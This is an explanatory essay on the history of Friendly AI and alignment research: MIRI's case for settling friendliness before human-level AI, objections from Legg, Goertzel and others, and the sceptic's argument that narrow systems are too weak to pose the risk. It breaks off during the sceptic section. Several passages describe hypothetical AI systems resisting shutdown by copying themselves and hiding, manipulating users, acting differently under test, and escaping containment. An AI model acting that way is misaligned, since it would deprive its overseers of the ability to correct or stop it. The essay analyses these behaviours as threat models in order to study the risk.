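# Why Friendliness Research Should Precede Human-Level AI, and What Failures of Narrow AI Show About It

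## What friendliness, narrow AI and human-level AI mean

Friendly AI is the older name for an artificial intelligence whose goals and actions benefit people and continue to do so as the system grows more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the idea for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some researchers have argued ever since that the theory needed to build such a system has to exist before anyone builds a machine that reasons as well as a person. Most of this research is now called AI alignment.

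That argument often starts with the claim that people must work out friendliness before human-level AI exists, because a powerful system with the wrong goals may leave no chance to correct it. A sceptic replies that the systems people can build are narrow, such as programs that play chess or detect pedestrians, and are too weak to create the danger, so researchers have nothing yet to fix or even study. The usual answer is that weak systems already kill people through ordinary bugs, so someone has to understand what a program will do before relying on it.

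Whether each claim answers the one before it, as it seems to, depends on what the speakers mean by their terms. "Friendliness" in particular has changed in both name and meaning since 2001.

### Narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

A narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing else. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) observe in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that adapting a narrow system to a new task often takes major modifications or a complete redesign. The need for such changes is a good practical test of narrowness. Narrow systems can still be highly skilled, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013) point out in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that computers far outperform people at arithmetic and chess. So when the sceptic calls narrow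 systems weak, the word has to mean that they can reason about and affect very little outside their tasks.

Human-level AI is a system about as good as people at general reasoning, including science, engineering and programming. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who use the common alternative name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), require performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, some of them new to the system, and a robust understanding of ordinary language. No existing system is generally accepted as an example. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are hard to classify as either narrow or human-level. One such model can translate, write code and summarise a contract without being redesigned, so it is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. But researchers disagree about how close these models are to the human level, partly because the same model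 can beat experts at one task and struggle with another that a child could do.

No superintelligence exists, but one would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expect it to excel in areas including scientific discovery, manufacturing, social aptitude and strategic action. They compare people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees trying to negotiate with humans.

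### The 2001 definition and its threshold

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI capable enough to be "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". The term covers any set of actions that a person would call friendly, and does not imply that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI exterminates humanity while turning the whole Solar System into computing hardware for the task. He guessed that at least 95% of people would agree that this is unfriendly, and a usable definition has to classify such cases at least as clearly as they would.

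The definition covers systems that have just learned to plan and every system beyond them, "perhaps far beyond". Yudkowsky concludes that a method is not a solution if it relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it will stop working as the AI improves. A chatbot that is harmless only because it cannot do much is not friendly in his sense.

However, the word "friendliness" does not apply to systems incapable of real-world planning, and this lower limit matters more to the dispute. For example, if a pocket calculator gives wrong answers, it is broken, and calling it unfriendly adds nothing.

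A distinction from the glossary of the same work helps show where the limit falls. Yudkowsky says that a device shows goal-oriented behaviour when it acts differently from different starting points so that the world ends up in a smaller range of states. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 72 degrees and the cooling at 74 does this, because a cold room and a hot room will both end up near 73. Goal-oriented cognition also requires the system to have a picture of how things are and a picture of the state it aims for, and to choose actions by predicting which will lead from the first to the second. The thermostat has neither picture, and the number 73 may not even appear in its program.

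Deep Blue comes closer to the threshold than one might expect, but it falls below it because its plans were not about the real world. It did plan by any ordinary standard. It stored the position on the board, searched forward through possible moves and chose the one whose predicted results scored best. But it could represent only chess positions. It had no model of Kasparov, the room or its own power supply, so it could not even consider winning by distracting its opponent.

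A driving system is harder to classify, because it fits the wording of the definition but almost none of its purpose. It builds a model of the road from its sensors, predicts where other cars and pedestrians will be, and chooses a path towards a destination, which is literally a real-world plan in pursuit of a goal. Yudkowsky discusses an AI that controls traffic, and says that friendliness there would come down to minimising accidents. But most of his design requirements don't apply to a driving system. He says the earliest of them becomes necessary when an AI can resist changes to its goals, or form the idea that its goals need protecting from change. A system that can only steer, brake and accelerate can do neither.

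A present-day AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser and a command line, so that it can carry out multi-step jobs. Given a goal in plain language, it divides the goal into steps, acts, looks at the results and revises. This meets the 2001 definition. The AI researcher David Krueger notes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that today's agents still function more like a tool that follows instructions and then waits for the next one, but the definition requires only plans in pursuit of goals, wherever the goals came from.

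The threshold for "friendliness" to apply therefore lies well below human-level AI, though the two are easy to confuse. In 2001 the sceptic could fairly say that the word had nothing to apply to, and Yudkowsky agreed that no commercial system was likely to threaten humanity "as of April 2001". Systems that plan now exist, so it makes sense to ask whether an existing system is friendly. Their ability to plan does not make them dangerous, and the sceptic may still be right that they are too weak to pose the large risk.

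### From friendliness to alignment

MIRI's research agenda changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between drafts of October 23 and November 20, 2014, according to a contributor writing as a member of the institute in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The contributor recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had suggested the new word, but another participant reports asking Russell in person and hearing him deny that he coined it. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* recounts how the name spread more widely in 2018, when a newsletter and then a research forum adopted it. The change seems to have been made partly because the old word misled people. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes a commenter who remembers that "friendly" and "unfriendly" caused confusion because their meanings were some way from the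 ordinary ones.

The thing that researchers were trying to make friendly changed along with the label. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes Yudkowsky's early work as a turn towards decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well among actions. At the top of his 2001 design are "supergoals", which the system pursues for their own sake. An action that the system predicts will lead to a supergoal, even through intermediate steps, usually inherits some of that supergoal's desirability, and the system takes the action that has inherited the most. The supergoals are hypotheses about what friendliness is, and the system treats its programmers' statements as evidence for or against them, which gives it a reason to accept correction. Yudkowsky expected the AI to learn most of the content of its goals from its teachers, but engineers would design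 the structure that held this content, and they could find where in the program the goals were kept. Muehlhauser and Bostrom still had a similar picture in mind when they described the problem as encoding human values in an AI's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes.

Today's systems are neural networks, and developers make them in a different way. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. The numbers start out random. Developers run text through the network, much of it from the internet, and at each point the network outputs a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, every fragment of a word). The error is called the loss, and it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7,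 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program works out which way to move each number to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

This produces a system that continues text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not follow instructions, but Krueger recalls that a user could type a short list of fruit in English and French, stop after "Apple", and expect the model to supply "Pomme". To make a model do what users ask, developers add training by reward. The model produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a score. The score may come from human raters, a second network that predicts what raters would prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring output more likely. Krueger compares the process to training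 a dog with treats.

Nobody writes a goal into the network. Developers choose what to reward, and the network's goal, if it has one, results from the adjustments made during training. Nobody knows where in the network to look for that goal, as one could look up the thermostat's 73 in its program. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe such systems as "grown rather than crafted" in a text that accompanies their 2025 book and is reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. An engineer who wants to know a trained network's goal has to infer it from behaviour, or from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the network computes internally.

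The standard for success also changed. Friendliness meant benefit to people in general. Alignment can still mean that, but Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who did most to spread the term, uses it for building AI systems that are "trying to do what their operators want them to do". Krueger calls the two senses "value alignment" and "intent alignment", respectively. A system that faithfully carries out a murderer's wishes is aligned in Christiano's sense but not friendly. Christiano gives his definition in a comment on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, where he also complains that Yudkowsky uses the word for all research relevant to making advanced AI turn out well, which is so broad that practically anything might count.

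The lower threshold disappeared once language models became useful. Researchers began to use "alignment" for the everyday work of getting them to follow instructions, although GPT-3 was not making plans. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of the period, dates the surge in this "pragmatic" research to 2020. Such research deals with current systems and leaves more fundamental questions aside. Some people do not count it as alignment. In the discussion under Christiano's comment, one participant argues that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions better simply makes it more capable. Christiano agrees that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, but he counts training it to follow instructions it already understands as alignment. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. As BlueDot's *What is AI alignment* notes, it is often very hard to tell whether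 a model failed because it could not do the task or because it was doing something else.

The sceptic's claim that there is "nothing yet to study" was close to true of friendliness in 2001, at least for systems one could experiment on, but it is plainly false of alignment as most researchers now use the term. The change in vocabulary does not settle whether studying today's models helps with the problem that "friendliness" referred to.

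### Two questions in one dispute

The third claim in the exchange, that bugs in narrow systems kill people, can support the conclusion that these failures matter in themselves, or the separate conclusion that they are evidence about what later, stronger systems will do.

The first conclusion doesn't depend on any theory about the future. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people, and rapid automated trading that contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the American stock market. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has good reason to want to prevent such failures.

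The second conclusion is harder to reach, and the amount of harm a failure causes is poor evidence for it. If a hospital program kills a patient because a programmer typed a wrong constant, the death matters a great deal, but an engineer can remove the fault by correcting the constant and will learn almost nothing about systems that plan. If a program in a laboratory game discovers a way to raise its score without playing the game, nobody is hurt, but a designer might reasonably worry that a more capable system, given a score to raise in the real world, would do the same kind of thing.

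The field's vocabulary has made the two conclusions easier to confuse. Krueger says in *Alignment and safety, part one* that around 2015 the phrase "AI safety" came to cover problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, as well as the risk of human extinction. He sees this as an effort to make concern about extinction more respectable.

Sotala and Yampolskiy move from narrow systems to general ones within a few sentences. They write that narrow systems sometimes take harmful actions before a human supervisor can react, and that general systems will need even more robust solutions for governing their behaviour because they will be more autonomous and more capable. This argument is reasonable, and the flash crash supports its first step, since the machines acted faster than people could supervise them. But the crash supports only that step, and is not evidence that a later system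 will have goals of its own that conflict with ours.

The deaths, then, do not fully answer the sceptic. The sceptic claimed that narrow systems are too weak to create the particular danger of a powerful system pursuing the wrong ends, and a fatal bug is consistent with that claim. The bug counts against the sceptic only if its cause would still operate in a much stronger system.

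## The case for settling friendliness before human-level AI

The argument for working out friendliness first depends on four premises, which its defenders rarely set out together:

1. Above some level of capability, people cannot undo an AI's failure.
2. The theory of how to make such a system friendly will take longer to develop than the warning people get before the system arrives.
3. Engineers cannot add safety to an AI once they have finished its architecture, meaning its basic design.
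4. Competing developers will not wait for the theory.

If a failure is permanent, the first system above the dangerous level has to be friendly already, and if the warning is short, researchers have to start before anyone can see the danger. The argument needs the premise about architecture because engineers might otherwise be able to finish a powerful system, leave it switched off and make it friendly afterwards. It also needs the premise about competitors, because if every developer would hold back until the theory was ready, a late start would only cause delay.

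The risks of permanent failure and a short warning are good reasons to start research early, but they do not show that the theory has to be complete before anyone designs the machine. That follows only if safety can't be added later. Most of the critics below agree that the research is worth doing, but dispute that it has to be finished before design begins.

### Whether a failure would be permanent

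The best-known early statement of the case is Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). A draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Such a mistake is normally harmless in research because the next experiment exposes it, and it is fatal only if the experiment can't be repeated.

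The usual reason for expecting this is the "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then see further improvements to make, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. If this happened quickly, the people supervising a weak system would face a much stronger one before they could react. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warns against assuming that the process would be slow because AI research is slow. He compares this to confusing the speed of physics research with the speed of a nuclear reaction.

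In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he came to take permanent failure seriously. In late 2002 he realised that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been disastrous if anyone had managed to build them. He had considered the possibility of a fundamental mistake and argued carefully for tolerating it, so he had not been careless in the ordinary sense. He compares this to having clever reasons for stepping on ground that may contain a landmine, since the reasons have no effect on the mine. He concludes that the only policy that would have saved him was refusing to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe.

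Engineers usually build useful machines before they have a full theory of their safety. The AI researcher Pei Wang made this point in 2012 by asking what would have happened if people had told the Wright brothers to work out how to make aeroplanes provably safe before trying to build one. But when an early aeroplane crashed, it killed the people on board and other engineers could examine the wreck, and aviation became safe largely through such examinations. The comparison therefore holds only if people survive their first serious failure with AI, contrary to the premise of the case for settling friendliness first.

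Yudkowsky and Soares make the premise central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into the time before and the time after an AI becomes capable of killing everyone. Researchers can test a method, watch it fail and try again before that point, but a failure afterwards leaves nobody to try again. A method developed on weaker systems therefore has to work the first time researchers rely on it to control an AI that is capable of killing everyone.

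Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this picture depends on a sudden leap in capability, for which the book offers little argument. If systems improve gradually, researchers will work on many of them, each slightly stronger than the last. The last harmless system will then closely resemble the first dangerous one, so most of what worked on the harmless system should still work. Defenders of the book reply that even gradual progress eventually produces a system able to take control, and that no earlier system will have had that option.

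This reply shows that there is a first dangerous system, but not that researchers will be badly prepared for it. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is also a single try, but years of practice make it much less risky. The premise is most worrying if capability jumps, or if a system behaves differently once it has the chance to take control. Otherwise, failure could still be permanent, but earlier attempts would make it less likely.

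### How much time the theory would need

The premise about lead time compares how long the theory of friendliness will take to develop with how much warning researchers will have before human-level AI arrives. If the theory takes 15 years and the first unmistakable sign comes five years ahead, researchers who wait for the sign will finish ten years late.

Nobody knows how long a theory of friendliness will take to develop or how long human-level AI will take to arrive, but an example shows how much the starting date can matter. In 2012 Wang estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2050. A 15-year programme to develop the theory would end in 2027 if it began in 2012, and in 2040 if it began in 2025. If the probability rises evenly between Wang's dates, the chance that human-level AI arrives before the theory is 38% with the 2012 start and 70%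 with the 2025 start.

The comparison changes when made from 2025. Wang's forecast implies a 30% chance of human-level AI by that year, but no system was generally accepted as human-level by then, so 70 percentage points of probability remained. Of these, 8 fall between 2025 and 2027, and 40 between 2025 and 2040.

| Research begins | Research ends | Chance that AI comes first, judged in 2012 | Same chance, judged in 2025 |
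|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2027 | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 2040 | 70% | 57% |

On either view, a delay of 13 years greatly increases the chance of being late. But the result is sensitive to the forecast. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who answered the same question, agreed with Wang about 2020 and 2030 but put the 90% date at 2040. Using his dates raises the 2012 figure for the late start from 70% to 90%.

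It is even more sensitive to the length of the research, which is an invented number here. If the theory takes 40 years, the early programme ends in 2052 and the late one in 2065, both after Wang's 90% date, so starting early hardly helps. The lead-time premise is therefore a strong argument for an early start only if the problem takes many years, but not so many that researchers will be late anyway. Someone who thinks the problem is far too hard to solve in time should want to slow down AI instead.

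People might also have more warning than the premise assumes. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, argues in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that an explosive improvement is very unlikely until some system has obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expects the path to that level to be "somewhat gradual". If so, people will have impressive but controllable systems for some time before the dangerous ones, though they may not use that time.

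### Whether engineers could add safety afterwards

The most detailed discussion of the premise about architecture took place in 2013, when five people met to argue about MIRI's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of that meeting. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, spoke for the organization. The others were Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

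Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching a project thirty years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. He knew of no technique that could turn a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser offered autopilot software as an imperfect comparison. Engineers who need guarantees about what a program will do choose a very different architecture from engineers who only want to solve the problem with little design effort. He thought the easiest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which no one thinking about safety from the beginning would build.

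Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to come at the beginning, arguing that the more technical research people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can introduce it. In this view, building safety in from the ground up requires the least research but far more outreach, because someone has to persuade developers to adopt a particular design from the start.

Amodei questioned whether a Friendly AI would become unsafe if its designers included a single module that nobody fully understood. He imagined Google selling, within 10 or 20 years, a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex. Because Google produced it by statistical learning, nobody could say in detail how it recognised anything, but customers could use it to fly a plane or guide a robot. He thought an AI capable enough to be dangerous could probably understand the module and its limitations, and could build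 similar modules itself.

Yudkowsky conceded that he would be "basically happy" to include the module if its learning algorithm was well understood and it only formed beliefs, without choosing actions. He gave the example of a part that searches for mathematical proofs. If the rest of the system checks each proof, it doesn't matter how the part found it, unless the part is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its container. He was more worried about parts that choose actions, and most worried about parts that change the system itself, because an error there could alter the whole system's purpose.

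This led him to an asymmetry between the two orders of construction. A designer who starts with a friendly architecture will find many places in it where any effective component will do. A designer who starts by combining whatever works has no reason to expect that the result will have a place for friendliness. Some of the pieces might be reusable, Yudkowsky said, but as for the overall architecture, "you probably can't slide FAI on top of that". (FAI is short for Friendly AI.)

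Yudkowsky's explanation was that observation can correct mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. If something alters a tenth of its goals, the other nine-tenths can't detect the change, because no observation contradicts a goal. Getting a system to work will therefore remove most of its serious false beliefs but may leave bad goals in place. When Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might break down first because of false beliefs, Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for an AI to be safe but not sufficient.

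Steinhardt questioned whether an AI's values are so different from its beliefs. If an AI inferred what to value from evidence about people, its values would depend on the same mechanisms as its beliefs, and damage to one would tend to show up in the other. Yudkowsky accepted that such a design was possible, but said someone would have to build the connection deliberately. He also expected specifying the right goals to be only about 10% of the work. The other 90% would go into designing the rest of the AI so that those goals kept their effect as it improved itself. If he was right, a team that added good goals to a finished system would still have most of the work to do.

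The group also considered restrictions that engineers might add to a system whose goals they did not trust. Amodei suggested storing as little internal state as possible between uses, so that an AI had less scope to manipulate its users over time. Yudkowsky imagined engineers who ask an AI for an aeroplane's wing, reset it, and then ask for the rest of the plane. He said that whatever led the AI to manipulate them the first time would do so again after the reset. He compared such restrictions to whack-a-mole because manipulation and many other dangerous strategies are useful for almost any goal, so a designer who blocks one should expect another. Amodei still thought it would be surprising if no design could significantly reduce these risks.

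#### The test of current practice

Developers now do most of their alignment training after pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. By then they have fixed the architecture and usually done most of the computation. The later training still strongly affects whether a model follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Depending on that training, the same pretrained network could become a helpful assistant or an abusive one.

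This is strong evidence against the premise, read literally. Engineers do add safety late, and it works well enough for hundreds of millions of people to use the results. Steinhardt's scale describes what happened better than Yudkowsky's asymmetry does. Steinhardt also predicted in 2013 that people would look for ways to specify goals without writing them by hand, because they would want AI to do increasingly complicated things. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the relevant problem. Steinhardt could name nobody, and Yudkowsky said he expected the same to be true in 30 years. Well within that time, companies adopted a method of the kind Steinhardt described, training on human ratings, although Yudkowsky wanted such a method to meet a much more demanding standard.

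However, the evidence comes only from systems that people can still correct. Yudkowsky had in mind a system strong enough to resist correction, and no developer has yet had to rely on late training in one. Late training often produces good behaviour without removing the ability to behave badly, and anyone who can adjust a model's weights can undo many of its refusals with a little more training.

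Today's models also fall outside the concession Yudkowsky made to Amodei, in which he accepted an opaque module that supplied beliefs to a design whose goals people could inspect. In a language model, the same opaque network both represents the world and chooses what to do, so engineers have no separate, legible part in which to put the goals. During the conversation, Yudkowsky supposed that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Their success made it normal to add safety late, and it also produced the kind of system that Yudkowsky thought nobody could make safe that way.

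### Legg's objection

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected to this order of work. He understood the strategy as finding an extremely robust solution to friendliness before building a powerful AI, and he called this risky in practice. He thought researchers would probably miss important things without a concrete design. He also expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness beforehand was unlikely to be the first to build one.

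The objection to the argument's conclusion is based on one of the argument's own premises, that competitors will not wait. If that is true, a careful group that waits will lose the race, and its theory may never affect the first human-level AI.

Yudkowsky replied that research on friendliness is research on AI, with the unstable designs ruled out. "Do the right thing" is not a separate module that a team can postpone, he wrote, because "it is the AI". Vladimir Nesov, another participant, argued that speed has no value in itself. If a plan doesn't lead to a good outcome, carrying it out before anyone else only brings the bad outcome sooner. He allowed that sketching designs might teach researchers something about friendliness, provided they did it to learn and not in the hope of building the AI.

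Legg was not persuaded. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's group was small and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to thought the whole idea of AI safety was "nuts". In his fuller reply, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he said he would prefer a machine that will "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly will because its makers never considered safety. He advised maximising the safety of the first powerful AI, whoever builds it.

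A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance that the careful group finishes first, *s* the chance of a good outcome if it does, and *r* the chance of a good outcome if a careless rival does. The overall chance of a good outcome is then *ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Suppose *r* is 1%. A group that insists on a nearly complete theory might have *s* = 90% but only *p* = 5%, which gives about 5.5% overall. If it settles for a partial theory and moves faster, it might have *p* = 40% and *s* = 30%, which gives 12.6%, so Legg's advice is much better. But if the partial theory yields only *s* = 5%, the total falls to 2.6%, and the group would have done better to keep working on the nearly complete theory.

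All of these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the one for how much safety a partial theory provides. Legg thought that safety comes in degrees. Yudkowsky thought that the problem was a "sheer blank wall", which a design either gets over or doesn't, and that being safer than other designs would not be enough. Another participant, Tim Tyler, objected that common sense suggests a range of outcomes, some more desirable than others. Neither view had much evidence in 2008. Safety clearly comes in degrees for today's models, since some refuse dangerous requests much more reliably than others, but it might not for a system that needs only one opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

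Yudkowsky also wrote that researchers fear being beaten by a rival because they can picture the headlines, while the prospect of killing everyone by their own mistake is not as real to them. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on catastrophic risks, was more moderate in the same discussion. He said that it can be right to take fewer precautions because a rival is more reckless, but that people go wrong when they apply this argument in a biased way. Every developer can apply it to every other, and if they all do, each will end up less careful than any of them wanted.

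### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel raised the deeper problem that the theory might be impossible to develop in advance. He was leading OpenCog, an open project to build a general AI, and had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. He wrote his 2010 post after the institute's admirers filled his blog's comments with hopes that his project would fail, because they feared it would kill everybody.

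Goertzel said he had never seen a clear logical argument for this position, so he reconstructed one. In his reconstruction, most possible minds would not be friendly to people. Human values are also complex and fragile, so an AI that started with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them. The argument's third claim is that a sudden, unstoppable growth in intelligence is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and its fourth is that this growth would probably end badly for humanity unless the AI began with a provably friendly design. Goertzel found the first claim "reasonably plausible" and doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms.

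He also doubted that anyone could prove a realistic AI friendly, partly because people cannot turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He proposed that developers instead build early general systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from these experiments, as in other sciences. Humanity would then decide, knowing much more, whether to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to create an "AGI Nanny" that guards against dangerous technologies.

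Karnofsky made a similar case in the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy transcribed. Yudkowsky had just compared people who hope to avoid the fundamental problem with ad hoc fixes to someone building a theorem-prover without understanding how an ideal one would work given unlimited computing power. He argued that even if engineers later settle for an approximation, they need to know what they are approximating. Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought it strange to attempt them with pure theory when progress in AI would supply better tools. He said the right laboratory was one in which "you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky did not object to having people supervise an AI, but wanted a concrete account of how the supervision would work so he could look for ways it would fail.

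*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses what happens if an early system turns out badly, using the example of a superhuman machine whose goal is to rearrange every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought the machine was unlikely to change this goal, because doing so would result in fewer Mickey Mouses. If he is right, experience will not correct a capable system that starts with the wrong goal. Goertzel suspected that no such machine was possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems may be driven partly by other processes, and may drift away from stupid goals as they interact with the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that the institute had none for its view either. Muehlhauser largely accepted the complaint about the institute's writing,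 and wished that someone there had written a formal statement of its position ten years earlier.

Events have favoured Goertzel's view of where useful knowledge comes from. Researchers learned how to train models on human ratings, and how such training fails, by working with real systems. Legg's warning about missing important things also looks justified, since Yudkowsky's 2001 design had goals that engineers could locate in the program, and today's networks do not. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this is a problem with the networks, and that developers chose their designs without asking whether anyone could make them safe.

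But an early start can still help if part of the theory has to wait for working systems. Suppose that 5 of the 15 years in the earlier example need only theory, and that the other 10 need language models, which were not useful for this work before about 2020. A programme that began in 2012 would finish the theoretical part in 2017, wait three years and end in 2030. This is three years later than before, which raises the chance that AI comes first from 38% to 50% under Wang's forecast, but still ten years earlier than a programme that began in 2025 would end.

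Goertzel's plan has a weakness in its final step, where humanity considers the evidence and decides together what to do. In the same post, he writes that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right, nobody may be able to make that collective decision, even if the experiments show that a pause is necessary. Like Yudkowsky's plan, his depends on competitors waiting, though at the end rather than the beginning.

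### What became of the programme

MIRI turned to technical research at the start of 2013. Yudkowsky wrote that year that it planned to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems between existing knowledge and a Friendly AI, and then fund work on them. One of these problems was the "Löbian obstacle", which concerns an AI that approves changes to itself only if it can prove them safe. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the kind such an AI would use can't prove that everything it proves is true. The AI therefore has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons by the same rules, even though it relies on those rules itself.

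MIRI did not complete the theory. In January 2024 it announced that it now thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Its first priority became policy, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, followed by public communication and then research. MIRI had come to agree with Legg's forecast that friendliness would take longer than powerful AI, but it concluded that nobody should build a powerful system yet, whereas Legg had concluded that careful people should help to build the first one.

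The change also reversed the institute's attitude to competition. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that he and Goertzel agreed that people are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. MIRI is now trying to bring about such a halt. The attempt is not hopeless, since AI companies did pause some of their own training in 2026, but pausing for a limited time is much easier than waiting for a theory with no completion date.

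In September 2026 OpenAI, which builds these systems, proposed a weaker version of the original demand, that safety cases should precede frontier training runs, the runs that produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. Asking for one before training makes sense if a model can do harm during training, because a check before release would then come too late.

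A safety case needs much less than the theory MIRI wanted. A developer can argue that the next model will be too weak to cause a disaster, or that the safeguards around it will hold, without knowing how to make a superintelligence friendly. The first argument is easier to support, but it stops working as models improve. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards could contain a very capable system or that the system would not try to cause harm, and the second is the old problem of friendliness.

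## The argument that narrow systems are too weak to pose the risk

A developer who argues that its next model is too weak to cause a disaster is saying about one model what sceptics have long said about AI in general. In full, the argument runs:

1. The feared outcome is that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people cannot stop it.
2. An AI can bring this about only if it can reason about the world in general, carry out long plans, understand its own situation and resist correction.
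3. Every existing system is narrow and lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. So no existing system can bring about the feared outcome.

The argument is valid, and it works even if only one ability is missing. But its conclusion covers only existing systems, so it doesn't show that later systems will be harmless or that research can wait. People who accept all four lines disagree about what to do next. The third line was true of every system in 2001, but someone has to check it again whenever the systems change.

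### Four abilities that a chess program lacks

Suppose engineers decide to switch off a chess program while it is winning a game. It can't win once it is off, so stopping the engineers would serve its goal. It has no way to stop them, and each of the four abilities would remove a different obstacle to doing so.

A chess program would need general reasoning to represent the threat of being unplugged. It would have to represent that people exist, that computers run on electricity, and that an engineer walking towards the wall may be about to pull out the plug. None of this is about chess, so a stronger program of the same kind as Deep Blue would still find only better chess moves.

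An AI resisting its engineers would need long plans, because stopping them once would not keep them from coming back. It might have to copy itself to another computer, find money to pay for that computer and avoid attention for months. A chess program looks many moves ahead, but the rules tell it exactly what each move will do. Outside the game, an AI would have to act on partial information and recover when a step failed. An AI that can't do this may still cause sudden harm, but people can then step in.

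To understand its own situation, the program would have to know that it is a program, that it runs on the machine with the plug, and that certain people can alter it. Without this knowledge, it could understand electricity and still not see that a power cut would affect its game. The same knowledge would let a system behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which would make its goals harder to discover.

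Finally, it would need some means of resisting. Alan Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, points out that Deep Blue could not move the pieces on a physical board. Understanding its predicament would not much help a program that can only output chess moves. An AI could resist through a network connection, a bank account, the power to run commands on other computers, or people it can persuade. Whether it has such means depends heavily on what its owners connect it to.

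An AI does not need all four abilities to cause a catastrophe. Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, gives the example of the missile defence system that the United States proposed in 1983, in which satellites would have detected a Soviet launch and destroyed the missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that a false alarm would probably start the war that the system was supposed to prevent. A machine with no general reasoning could start a war this way if people gave it the weapons. However, the friendliness argument is about an AI that gains power nobody meant it to have, which does seem to require all four abilities.

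### Three conclusions from the same premise

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, concludes that people should wait. In an interview for Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he does not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he does not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. In *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he adds that people have not even landed on Mars.

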